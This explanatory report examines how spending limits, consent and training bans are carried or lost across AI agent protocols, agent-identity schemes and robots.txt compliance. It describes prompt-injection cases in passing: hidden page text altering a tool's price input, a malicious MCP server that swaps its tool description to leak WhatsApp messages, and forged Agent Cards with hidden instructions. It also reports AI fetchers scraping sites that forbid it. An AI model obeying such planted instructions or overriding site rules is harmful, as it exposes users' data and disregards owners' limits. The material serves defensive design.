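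People also tend to grant more than a task needs. Tymshare gave its compiler access to a whole directory when the compiler only needed to write one file there. A traveller who doesn't know which permissions a booking requires may well give the agent access to the entire account. Even Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's system for cloud permissions. Macaroons make it easy to narrow a permission, but somebody still has to work out what the task requires.

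Revoking a token usually requires a live check. If the ticket site keeps each macaroon's secret key in a database, it can delete the key, but this cancels both the first agent's token and the second agent's. To allow only the second agent's token to be cancelled, the first agent has to plan ahead, for example by adding a restriction that requires fresh proof from a revocation service. That service then has to be available whenever the second agent searches. A short expiry time removes the need for the service, but a token that lasts ten minutes may keep working for up to ten minutes after the traveller changes her mind. Public-key tokens need the same precautions, because cancelling a token doesn't invalidate its signature, and a service that checks only the signature will still accept the token.

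## What do today's agent protocols carry about permission?

Buying the train ticket involves passing the search from the traveller's agent to a second agent, querying the ticket site, and paying. Each step now has its own protocols. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents give each other work, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and AP2 and x402 handle payments. All of them can carry some proof of authority, but only AP2 has a standard place for the traveller's 80-euro limit.

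### Connecting to a tool with MCP

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP *server*, which offers *tools*. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs. The agent's software, called the *client*, fetches the list of tools, and the language model chooses from it.

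Suppose the ticket site's server offers `search_fares` and `buy_ticket`. The site doesn't have to require a login, because authorisation is optional in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). If the site does require one, the connection uses OAuth:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server replies with code 401, the address of a document about itself, and the scope the request needs, such as `fares:search`.
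2. The document names an *authorisation server*, which handles logins and issues tokens. The client identifies itself there, preferably by giving the address of a public file that describes it.
3. The client opens a browser window, where the traveller logs in and approves the scope.
4. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
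5. The client attaches the token to every request. The ticket site's server checks that the token is valid, names this server as its destination, and covers the tool.

In steps 3 and 4, the client must specify which MCP server the token is for. A server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass on the tokens it receives. For example, if a travel agency's MCP server connects the traveller to a ticket site, it needs a separate token for that site. This prevents a version of the confused deputy problem, in which the agency's server misuses a token that the traveller gave it for something else. However, the ticket site may then be able to identify only the agency and not the traveller.

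If the agent later tries to buy a ticket with its search token, it gets a reply like this (shortened):

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="tickets:buy"
```

The client should then request a new token with both scopes, which normally means asking the traveller again. This works well if the site's owner has divided the scopes sensibly. But if the first 401 reply doesn't name a scope, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only basic scopes. If the owner includes `tickets:buy`, agents will ask for permission to buy before they have searched for anything.

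The scope `tickets:buy` also allows a purchase at any price. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, can express an amount, but it is not among the standards that MCP's authorisation builds on. The site could add a `max_price` input to its tool, but the language model would fill it in, so hidden text on a fares page could change the value.

### Approvals and tool hints

The traveller has now approved a scope, but not a particular ticket. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) states that there "should" always be a person who can refuse a tool call, and that clients should show the inputs before sending them. In technical standards, "should" is a recommendation that developers may set aside for good reasons, so a client that buys tickets without asking can still conform to MCP.

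The ticket site can also ask for confirmation. Its server answers the `buy_ticket` call with `input_required` and a question such as "Pay 72 euros?", and the client repeats the call with the answer. The Agentic AI Foundation says the connection no longer has to stay open while the person thinks. But the client supplies the answer, so the site can't tell whether it came from the traveller or the agent, as with a tick box on a web page.

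Many clients decide when to ask by looking at *annotations*, which are labels that a server puts on its tools. In March, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) described the four that concern behaviour:

| Annotation | What it claims | If the server leaves it out | What a client might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | Assume it changes things | Skip the confirmation |
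| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Assume they may | Show a warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | Assume it has | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | Assume it does | Treat the results with suspicion |

The server's owner writes these annotations, and nothing checks them. If the ticket site marks `buy_ticket` as read-only, a client that relies on this annotation will let the agent buy tickets without a confirmation prompt. Clients must therefore treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of an annotation it couldn't trust. The maintainers answer that annotations can help inside a company that runs its own servers, but that most clients trust any server the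 user has installed.

How a server looks at installation is a poor test of whether it can be trusted later. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes an attack on a client connected to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious one. The malicious server showed a harmless tool description at installation, then switched after its second use to one containing instructions that led the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages.

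Even accurate labels describe only one tool at a time. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone, but much less safe when combined with one that reads strangers' web pages and another that sends messages. Users often combine tools from several servers, and no single server's owner can label the combination.

MCP also has to connect separate calls, for example when an agent holds a seat and pays for it later. Since July the protocol has had no sessions, so the ticket site would return a reference such as `hold_4821`, and the agent would send it back with the payment. The specification states that such a reference is a name, not a capability, so a site that requires a login should check on every call that the caller may use that hold. On a site without logins, anyone who learns the reference can use it.

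An optional extension for long-running tasks is vaguer about this. The security firm Mindgard (2026) searched the extension's text for words such as "owner" and "identity" and found none. The extension does allow a server to treat a task's identifier as a credential.

### Handing work to another agent with A2A

Google announced A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0.0 followed on 12 March 2026, according to AuthZed. It was still the version in use this autumn; MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* list it as the target of software released on 2 November. A2A is designed for cases where the other agent may belong to another company and outsiders can't see how that agent works.

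An agent's operator publishes an *Agent Card*, a file at a fixed address on its site. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, description, version, connection addresses and skills. Each skill has an identifier, such as `search-fares`, a short description and some tags. It describes something the agent offers but doesn't grant other agents permission to use it. The card can also list *security schemes*, which are the kinds of login the agent accepts. The calling agent must obtain credentials elsewhere and send them in the HTTP headers, outside the A2A messages (Red Hat, 2025).

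The second agent's operator can require a different OAuth scope for each skill, so the traveller's agent might be able to use `search-fares` but not `book-seat`. These scopes restrict only the second agent's callers, so the traveller can't use them to control the second agent.

A forged card can send work to the wrong place. Another post by the Agentic AI Foundation describes attackers who copy a trusted card and change only the address. It also describes attackers who hide instructions in a card's descriptions, which go straight into the calling agent's model. Operators can sign their cards to expose forgeries, but signing a card and checking the signature are both optional in AG2, a framework that supports A2A, according to its *Card Signing* documentation. A signature also doesn't stop a dishonest operator from hiding instructions in its own card.

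The first agent starts the work by sending a message, and the second agent opens a *task* with its own identifier, state and history. The task is normally "submitted", then "working", and ends as "completed", "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". The second agent returns any results, such as a list of fares, as *artifacts*. It can also pause for more information or authorisation.

The pause for authorisation could help people oversee agents. If the second agent needs access to the traveller's railcard account, it can set the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, and the request can travel back through the chain of agents until it reaches a person. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A deliberately leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone revokes it. The traveller may think she has allowed one look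 at her railcard, while the second agent's operator keeps the access for a year. This gap is real, though AGNTCY has a reason to stress it because it develops identity tools that would fill it.

The second agent receives very little information about the traveller's limits. The credentials in the headers may identify the traveller, the first agent's software or both. The spending limit would be in the message, perhaps as "find the cheapest fare to Lyon, 80 euros at most". A model will usually understand this, but the wording doesn't show whether 80 euros is a preference for sorting results or a limit the traveller would enforce. The first agent could send the number as structured data instead, but A2A has no standard field for it, so the two operators would have to agree on one beforehand. If the second agent passes part of the job to a third, it has to repeat the limit.

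### Paying with AP2 and x402

AP2, a protocol that Google leads, deals with this problem by having people sign their limits in documents called *mandates*. Version 0.2 came out in April 2026, according to Eco. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a *checkout mandate* for what the agent buys and a linked *payment mandate* for the money.

Each comes in two stages. An *open* mandate contains the user's conditions before there is anything in the basket, and a *closed* mandate approves one final purchase. For the train ticket, the exchange could work like this:

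1. The traveller signs an open mandate for a ticket from Paris to Lyon at 80 euros or less.
2. The first agent chooses a ticket, and the site signs the terms, which include a price of 72 euros.
3. The traveller or the agent signs a closed mandate for that ticket. According to UCP, a shopping protocol that can carry AP2 mandates, this signature also covers the site's signature, so neither side can change the terms afterwards.
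4. The parties check the mandates, the payment goes through, and receipts record the result.

Suppose hidden text has convinced the agent that a 200-euro ticket costs 72. The site's signed terms still contain the real price, so the purchase fails if someone compares the closed mandate with the open one. Like a macaroon's price limit, this check doesn't rely on a language model.

Step 3 also removes an old ambiguity about what the traveller confirmed. A closed mandate signed by the traveller shows approval of this ticket at this price, while one signed by the agent shows only that the traveller set conditions earlier. A site that needs a person to confirm each payment can require the traveller's signature.

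Signed limits could lead the traveller to pay more. If a site can read in the open mandate that she would pay 80 euros, it might be less likely to offer her the ticket for 72. The format allows people to hide some fields, but hiding the limit would also prevent the site from checking it.

x402 is much simpler. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released it in May 2025, and version 2 followed in December. It uses HTTP's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been reserved for decades without a standard use. The x402 exchange goes roughly as follows:

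1. The client requests something, such as a page of fares.
2. The server replies with code 402 and a header listing the payments it accepts.
3. The client chooses one, signs a payment and repeats the request.
4. The server has the payment checked and settled, then returns the page.

A third party called a *facilitator* checks and settles the payment, usually in stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. According to API Evangelist's *x402*, the client needs no account with the seller. This suits an agent that pays a fraction of a cent to read a page on a site it has never visited.

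The payment protocol x402 puts the seller's price in a header but has no place for the buyer's limit. A traveller who wants to spend at most 80 euros has to rely on the wallet software to refuse anything higher. The seller's site can't tell whether a person approved the payment.

### The train ticket from end to end

This is what happens to the three rules from the example as the purchase moves through the protocols:

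| Rule | A2A, to the second agent | MCP, to the ticket site | AP2 | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at most 80 euros | Free text | Lost, unless the site adds an input for it | Carried in the open mandate | Lost; the wallet must apply it |
| A person must confirm payment | Can pause the task, but the approval's meaning is undefined | Carried as an answer that the client fills in | Carried if the traveller signs the closed mandate | Lost |
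| No AI training on the fares pages | Free text | Free text | Lost | Lost |

Agent protocols carry the ban on training least well. On the website, it was at least a line in robots.txt that any crawler could read. An agent that gets the same fares through an MCP tool might never open robots.txt. MCP has standard labels for a result's intended audience and priority, but none for its permitted uses. The site could add its own label in the `_meta` field, which holds extra data, but ordinary clients couldn't interpret it. When the second agent passes the fares to the first as an artifact, any note about training may be lost in a language model's summary.

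The protocols compare as follows on the wider set of things an overseer might want:

| | MCP | A2A | AP2 | x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | User approves scopes in a browser; prompts for each call are recommended | Task can pause for authorisation | User signs conditions or an exact purchase | Wallet's key signs each payment |
| Delegation | No standard way yet to give a sub-agent less | Credentials may name the user, the software or both | Agent may buy within signed conditions | None |
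| Provenance | Servers name themselves, unsigned | Optional signature on the Agent Card | Signed terms and payment | Signed payment |
| Usage limits | None | None | None | None |
| Revocation | Left to the authorisation server | Undefined for permissions given during a task | Depends on whoever checks the mandate | Payer can stop signing; settled payments are usually final |
| Logging | Old logging feature being phased out; optional trace identifiers | Task history | Receipts | Record of payment |

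Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) advises developers to replace the protocol's old logging feature with OpenTelemetry, a widely used system for monitoring software. The July revision also describes how to attach a trace identifier to each call, which lets an operator connect all the calls in one task, even across several servers. This is probably better for oversight than the old feature, but only if everyone involved keeps the records.

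### What operators switch on

The evidence suggests that many operators don't use optional protections. The NSA reports, without giving a number, that many MCP implementations omit authentication. Those that include it often don't distinguish permission to read data from permission to delete it. Many keep no logs or very limited ones. A server can also gain new abilities after the user approves it, often without a second approval.

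The NSA illustrates the risk of broad permissions with an example from GitHub, where programmers store code. Users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access to act for them. A malicious tool could then read their private code and publish it in a public repository without exceeding the permission they had granted.

The guidance dates from May, before the current revision, but MCP's maintainers describe similar habits in their November roadmap, which says existing servers rely on access keys that users paste in and on long-lived tokens. The July revision may not help careless operators much. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* argues that the revision moves important security duties from the protocol to developers. The seat-hold reference is an example, since each site now has to write its own check.

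A newer extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Enterprise-Managed Authorization, lets an employer decide centrally which MCP servers its staff can reach, so employees no longer approve each connection in a browser. The MCP blog lists the extension as stable. This should reduce careless approvals, but the person whose email an agent reads may never see a permission request.

### Work on the gaps

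MCP's authorisation is designed for a person who is present to consent in a browser. This doesn't suit the second agent, which runs on another company's computers while the traveller does something else. The maintainers want to fix this in the coming releases, the next of which is due on 30 March 2027. They plan to finish support for DPoP, a method that ties a token to a private key so that a thief can't use the token without the key. They also plan a standard way for agents to act under their own identity or a user's, using *token exchange*, in which a program trades one token for another that can grant less access. Proof that a person is present is under discussion but not yet promised.

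The maintainers are coordinating this with two IETF working groups. An IETF (2026) draft from July proposes a framework for authenticating and authorising AI agents using existing standards. It is an individual proposal and could expire without becoming a standard. Another IETF (2026) draft, from September, would give code 402 an official meaning by defining a "Payment" scheme for HTTP. It leaves each payment method to a separate document.

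The main proposal for A2A uses a standard from the OpenID Foundation. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) argues that agents have no standard way to prove whose authority they act on. An experimental A2A extension would let the second agent pause a task and request a signed credential, such as proof from the traveller's bank that the first agent may act for her. The bank would not need to take part in the conversation.

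Nearly all of this concerns who is acting and with what authority. The closest thing to a usage limit is a draft for MCP that would label data by sensitivity and trustworthiness. People at GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after problems in their own systems. A client could use such a label to keep private data away from a tool that sends messages, but the label alone would not show an AI company that it should leave the fares pages out of a training set.

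### Should the core protocols carry such rules?

MCP's maintainers have a serious argument for keeping most rules out of the protocol. They separate *hints*, which help software make a decision, from *contracts*, which are useful only if they are true. A promise that a tool can't send data elsewhere is a contract, and network controls can enforce it but a label can't. If the protocol had a field for the promise, developers might rely on it and skip the controls.

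They also ask what a client would do differently if it read a proposed label. Many proposals have no clear answer, and thousands of developers have to implement every field added to the core. Users also disagree about what they want. People who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and prefer to confine the agent, while large companies want more labels than MCP has. A company can try out a rule in `_meta` and propose it for the core once it has worked in practice. AP2 is some evidence for this approach, because its designers could add signed spending limits without waiting for MCP or A2A to change.

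But private fields work only between parties that have already agreed on them. The traveller's agent, the second agent and the ticket site may belong to three companies that have never dealt with each other. If each has its own field for a spending limit, the limit becomes free text at the first handover. Leaving things undefined also lets two operators follow A2A correctly and still disagree about whether a traveller's approval has expired. And the NSA's findings suggest that many developers leave out optional protections.

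The case for a shared format seems stronger for spending limits. Ordinary software could check a limit using only a few fields for the amount, the expiry date and the person who set it, and a signature would let a stranger verify those fields. A2A could carry this record without enforcing it, and the party handling the payment could refuse any payment over the limit.

A ban on training can only be a hint, but the maintainers' own questions have fairly good answers in this case. The client could act on the label by storing it with the fares and leaving them out of any training data. The label would still be useful if some operators ignored it, because honest operators currently receive the fares with no sign that the owner objects to training.

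## How can a site tell who an agent is and where content came from?

Many of the rules described so far name the agent they apply to. The ticket site's robots.txt file has a group for FareBot, and an agents.txt file can give a named agent a higher request limit. Such rules fail when names are easy to fake, because a scraper can call itself FareBot to get FareBot's privileges, and FareBot can avoid its own restrictions by calling itself Chrome.

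Some operators therefore publish the IP addresses that their requests come from. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain why this works poorly. Cloud companies own many of these addresses and rent them out, so a published list is weak evidence of who is using an address. An operator can buy its own, but they are expensive and may come with a bad reputation. A crawler could agree on a secret password with each of a few partner sites, but not with every site it visits. An agent that uses another program's name isn't always trying to deceive, since one built on Chrome's software may present itself as Chrome so that pages display properly.

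### Signing a request with Web Bot Auth

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their protocol, Web Bot Auth, identifies agents by digital signature, using RFC 9421, the general standard for signing parts of an HTTP message. An IETF working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. If the second agent's operator used it, a search for fares would go like this:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a file at a fixed address on its own site, `search-agent.example`.
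2. The agent prepares its request and lists the parts it will sign. These must include the ticket site's host name or the full address of the page, and the location of the operator's keys. The signature also covers a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The agent computes the signature and sends it with the request.
4. The ticket site fetches the operator's key file, or uses a saved copy, and finds the matching key.
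5. The site checks the signature against the request it received. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, the site applies whatever rules it has for that operator.

The request might look like this, with the key and signature shortened:

```
GET /fares/paris-lyon HTTP/1.1
Host: tickets.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://search-agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
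                      "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796464800; expires=1796465100;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:kT3xQ9...:
```

Here `@authority` is the host name, and the signature expires after five minutes. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours. Until then, anyone who sees the request can copy the signature, and what they can do with it depends on what the agent signed:

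| Parts signed | Requests for which a copied signature remains valid |
|---|---|
| Host name | Any request to the ticket site, including one to the checkout |
| Host name, method and path | The same page, with other search terms or content |
| Method and full address | The same search, with other content |
| Method, full address and a digest of the content | The same request again |

To comply, an agent needs to sign only the host name in the first row. Patton (2025), also of Cloudflare, told an IETF mailing list in October that he and Jonathan Hoyland feared RFC 9421 signatures might not be secure enough for this purpose. They proposed binding each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. Meunier and Major's draft signs only at the HTTP message level, partly so that signatures still work after passing through intermediaries. A site that wants more protection can ask for a fresh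 signature containing a one-time value.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at `search-agent.example` signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. The ticket site can still use it to recognise a returning visitor and to count and limit that visitor's requests.

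This makes rules that allow a named agent much more reliable, because an impostor can't produce the signature. Rules that block a named agent improve less, because the operator can stop signing or publish new keys at another address, and the draft doesn't try to prevent either. A missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent, since most requests, including those from people's browsers, are unsigned.

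The signature identifies `search-agent.example`, so a site has to know that this name and FareBot belong together before it can apply its robots.txt rule for FareBot. The draft also has no way to revoke a stolen key. An operator can only remove the key from its published key file and wait for sites to discard their saved copies, which the draft's sample file allows them to keep for 24 hours.

### Connecting an agent to a user

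Web Bot Auth doesn't cover delegation. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent fetches a page through another company's browser, and both the agent and the browser sign the request. The browser's signature shows that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Neither signature shows that Alice wanted the page.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose credentials for this purpose. They extend OpenID Connect, the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and use three tokens:

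| Token | What it would contain for the train ticket |
|---|---|
| User ID token | Information about the traveller, from her login provider |
| Agent ID token | An identifier for the agent, possibly with its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | Permission to search fares until 18:00, signed by the traveller |

The delegation token also contains a reference to each of the other two, such as a hash (a short value computed from a token's contents). If an agent attaches the traveller's permission to a different user or agent, the references won't match. The ticket site checks all three tokens before it grants access. It would then have better evidence than the first agent's word that the traveller exists.

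South and colleagues propose turning a user's plain-language instructions into formal permissions for the user to check, much as Marro and colleagues' tool does for site owners. They also suggest that a second agent could send the first a structured version of the limits as it understands them, such as "search Paris–Lyon fares, no payments", for the traveller or the first agent to approve. This would expose misunderstandings early. But users can miss errors in a long list of permissions, and the second agent's operator still has to enforce the confirmed limits.

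A delegation token records what the traveller permitted earlier, so it may be out of date by the time the agent pays. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking authority again at each transaction. Its system reserves money against both a per-purchase limit and a total limit, then issues a single-use credential. A macaroon's limit on single purchases could let an agent buy two 60-euro tickets, but a total limit of 80 euros would block the second purchase.

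### Identifying one session

An operator may run millions of conversations at once, and prompt injection may have taken over only one of them. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes identifiers for individual instances, each roughly equivalent to a single chat session. Each ID has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. It can also link to documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that this one created.

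Suppose the traveller's agent malfunctions and starts flooding several travel sites with requests. Each site could cancel the agent's access token, but that wouldn't stop it from moving to the next site. With a common ID, the sites could report the same instance to the company running it, which could shut it down. Chan and colleagues also describe a user whose agent creates other agents to make scam calls. A telephone company that recorded the agents' IDs could help the police trace them to the original user. The researchers concede that the police might also be able to do this with IP addresses, but more slowly.

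IDs need protection against forgery, including agents copying another agent's real ID. Users could also lend their IDs, or paste an old conversation into a new session to break the link between the two. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums or contact people, and say services should still admit agents without IDs.

### Naming the operator behind a platform

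A signature may also identify the wrong company for a site's purposes. Thousands of businesses run agents on shared platforms, and a site owner who trusts the platform may not trust all its customers. Cloudflare's Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, proposed in July 2026 that intermediaries name the operator in an existing HTTP header called Forwarded:

```
Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"
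```

The second part declares what the operator will do with the page. The value `immediate` means the operator will store and reuse nothing, `reference` covers indexing, excerpts and links, and `full` covers summaries and reproduction. Cloudflare is testing the same three values in robots.txt, so a site could compare what it allows with what the operator declares.

The `Forwarded` header was a questionable choice. *Forwarded HTTP Extension* (Petersson and Nilsson, 2014) warns that everyone who handles a request can change the header, including the client that sends it. The standard also requires the `for` value to be an IP address, the word "unknown" or a label that starts with an underscore. `openai` is none of these, so software that follows the standard strictly could reject Cloudflare's example. A platform could include the header in its Web Bot Auth signature so that the site could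 detect later changes. The site would still depend on the platform to name its customer correctly, and on the customer to tell the truth about its plans.

Cloudflare penalizes false declarations by removing an operator's "Verified" status, which it gives to operators that represent themselves honestly and don't abuse their access. Lee and Becker call this "a deterrent with teeth", because more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. The threat is serious, but it works only for abuse that Cloudflare can detect, and training on a site's content is hard to detect.

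| Scheme | What the site learns | What a dishonest party could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which published key signed the request | Return under a new address |
| Delegation token | Which user authorised which agent, and for what | Ignore limits that no site checks |
| Instance ID | Which session sent the request | Lend the ID or start a new session |
| Forwarded header | Which operator the platform names, and the declared use | Declare one use and pursue another |

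### Do shops admit agents that identify themselves?

Operators have little reason to adopt any of this if sites turn away agents that identify themselves as automated. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a study of merchants' websites by the company Evolutionairy AI, provides the best evidence so far. On 30 September 2026, the researchers visited the home pages of 555 merchants with a simple program that downloads pages and an automated Chrome-type browser. Both gave their name and a link to the company in the User-Agent header, and neither tried to get around a block.

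| Result | Simple program | Automated browser |
|---|---|---|
| Readable page | 418 | 423 |
| Challenged or refused | 87 | 108 |
| Nearly empty page | 24 | 0 |
| No response | 22 | 20 |
| Forbidden by robots.txt | 4 | 4 |

Most shops let the software in, but neither program could read the home page at 105 sites (18.9%). The share ranged from 8% of sports and venue sites to 43% of travel sites (15 of 35). Some sites gave contradictory instructions. Servers at 63 sites refused or throttled requests for robots.txt itself, which under the robots.txt standard leaves a crawler free to proceed. Twelve sites published llms.txt, a file meant to guide language models, although neither program could read their home pages.

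The researchers examined four large merchants more closely, and three blocked the declared software from the pages with offers. They then had an AI assistant visit those three in an ordinary browser, with a person approving each step. The browser sent Chrome's or another browser's usual name and opened all the pages.

The study can't establish that sites penalise software for identifying itself, though the results look that way. The ordinary browser differed in several ways besides its name, and the 555-site survey had no comparison with software that hid its identity. Some sites may refuse all automated visitors, or all visitors from Ontario, where the researchers ran the test. Their software also didn't sign its requests and wasn't registered with any bot-management service. The survey covered home pages on a single day, and its list of merchants favours large brands. A better test would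 send signed, declared but unsigned, and undeclared requests to the same pages from the same place.

Even so, an operator has reasons to hide its identity, since its agent may get into more shops and its violations are harder to count. For example, the figures PPC Land (2026) reports on fetchers reaching forbidden pages cover only fetchers that could be identified. Lee and Becker want honest agents to get more access, yet Cloudflare now blocks agents, even Verified ones, by default on pages with advertisements at new domains. An agent that passes for a person's browser could still get in. Signatures will make honesty worthwhile only if site owners give signed agents something anonymous ones don't get, such as a higher request limit.

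### Where content came from

Agents also need to know whether the content they receive is genuine. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, attaches a signed record called a *manifest* to a file such as a photograph. The manifest can record which camera or program produced the image and how it was edited. It also contains a hash of the image. A recipient can detect any change made since signing by recalculating the hash and checking the signature. A valid manifest shows who signed the statements and that the statements belong to this file, but they may still be false.

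Manifests can also carry statements about AI. A photographer can allow, forbid or set conditions on each of four uses: training generative models, training other models, input to a model, and data mining. Unlike a line in robots.txt, the statement is in the file, so it can stay with a copy. If the ticket site put a refusal in its press photographs, a company that bought them from a scraping firm could still find it.

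A photograph can lose its manifest when a platform compresses it on upload, and a screenshot creates a new file without one. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how well such metadata, or watermarks hidden in the content, would withstand deliberate removal. Many cameras and programs never add a manifest. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show that an image is fake, that a person made it, or that the photographer has no objection to AI training.

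Purchases raise a similar question about the terms an agent saw. If the traveller disputes a charge, each available record can support a different claim, according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The agent's own log | What the agent reports having seen |
| An offer signed by the shop | That the shop committed to those terms |
| A copy captured by an independent witness | That the shop displayed the terms at a certain time |
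| The payment company's record | The amount, the seller, the time and the payment status |

At the four merchants examined closely, the agent's own log was the only record available before purchase. Payment mandates such as AP2's would add a signed offer, but only at merchants that use them.

Better records wouldn't help with terms that a shop never states. In a separate assessment of 330 online stores, automatic rules could work out the full price, including tax and shipping, at only 18. The true number is probably higher, because a later check by an AI model found that the rules often missed terms that were on the page. But one resort, for example, included a mandatory charge in its nightly rate and didn't mention tax, so an agent with a fixed budget could read the whole page and still not know whether it could afford the stay.

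### Privacy, small operators and gatekeepers

Identifying agents can also expose their users. South and colleagues warn that a login provider involved in every delegation could follow a person's agents from site to site. Using a different pseudonym for each site would reduce this tracking, as would credentials that reveal only the facts a site needs. Chan and colleagues compare long-lived IDs to cookies and worry that companies could use the IDs to rank people or influence their agents. Web Bot Auth carries less of this risk if operators follow its advice to use keys that represent a company or service instead of a person. The site then learns less about whose request it is, so it can't use the signature to check the user's consent.

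Another objection is that people who run their own agents could be locked out. Chan and colleagues suggest a free, automatic service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for small websites to get security certificates. Web Bot Auth is already fairly open, since anyone with a website can publish a key without permission, and doing so costs much less than buying IP addresses. But a new key has no reputation, so a site that admits only well-known operators will still refuse it. Lee and Becker acknowledge that their system may not extend beyond "users who can afford to be identifiable". They suggest exploring ways to limit requests without identifying the sender.

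The companies that decide which agents are trustworthy could become very powerful. In the survey of 555 merchants, 119 challenged or refused at least one of the two programs, and a single bot-management service was responsible for 61 of those cases. When the technology news site DIGIT raised the concern about gatekeepers with Cloudflare, a representative replied that customers set the policies: "It's not us, it's them." This is only partly convincing, because although customers can change the settings, Cloudflare chooses the defaults and decides what counts as Verified, and many site owners will never revisit either.

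Any site can check a signature, so the protocol doesn't require a gatekeeper. But judging thousands of unfamiliar operators is much more work, so most sites will probably rely on somebody's list. If there were several competing lists, an operator wrongly excluded from one could still get access to sites that used another. An operator that lost its Cloudflare status for dishonesty could do the same, which would weaken Cloudflare's penalty.

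## Do crawlers and AI agents obey the rules they are given?

Some crawlers and agents do, depending on the program and the rule. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all let site owners use robots.txt to control their automatic crawlers, but they disagree about whether it applies when their software fetches a page because a person asked a question. In a test on 1,626 sites that forbid scraping, most language models nearly always scraped the site when a user told them to.

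### Crawlers on a university's websites

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, studied how crawlers react when the rules change. They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites at Duke University in February and March 2025. They tried three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt on one busy site, for two weeks each, and only observed the other sites.

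Crawlers were less likely to obey stricter rules. Crawlers that gather data for search engine optimisation, which aims to make sites rank higher, were the most obedient. Ordinary search engine crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI assistants and crawlers for training data came in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely requested robots.txt.

Kim and colleagues measured compliance with a ban on the whole site as the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself. A bot could therefore break the ban and still score 90%, by reading the file nine times and fetching one page. A score of 100% means the bot fetched nothing but robots.txt. ChatGPT-User, the program that loads pages for people using ChatGPT, got that score.

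The three versions ran one after another on a single site, so some of the differences may be due to timing. For example, one search engine crawler, YisouSpider, made 16% of all visits and was unusually active in mid-March. Kim and colleagues also had to identify bots by the names they gave. Known bots made only 42% of the visits, and the rest came from people and from software that didn't identify itself. Some apparent violations by well-behaved bots came from impostors using their names.

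A smaller study by Liu et al. (2025) had more encouraging results. Seven AI bots visited the researchers' site, and all six whose operators had promised to respect robots.txt did so. ByteDance had made no such promise for the seventh, Bytespider, which did not respect the file. Seven bots are too few to estimate a general compliance rate, but the results suggest that an operator's published policy predicts the behavior of its declared crawlers fairly well.

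### Fetchers that answer a person's question

Policies differ much more for *user-triggered fetchers*, which load a page because a person asked an AI system a question. ChatGPT-User is one of these, and its perfect score may be out of date. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI used to list ChatGPT-User among the programs that site owners could control through robots.txt, but later removed it.

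*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what these fetchers do. Between September and November 2026, the researchers set up two websites and asked AI services questions about the pages. Each address contained a tag unique to one service, so the researchers knew which service had sent a request even if the software identified itself as Chrome.

| Fetcher | Operator's policy on robots.txt | Did it request the file? |
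|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude-User | Follows it | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" | No |
| xAI's fetcher | None stated | No request that could be linked to xAI |
| Google's user-triggered fetchers | "Generally ignore" it | Not in this part of the study |
| Perplexity-User | Generally ignores it | Not in this part of the study |

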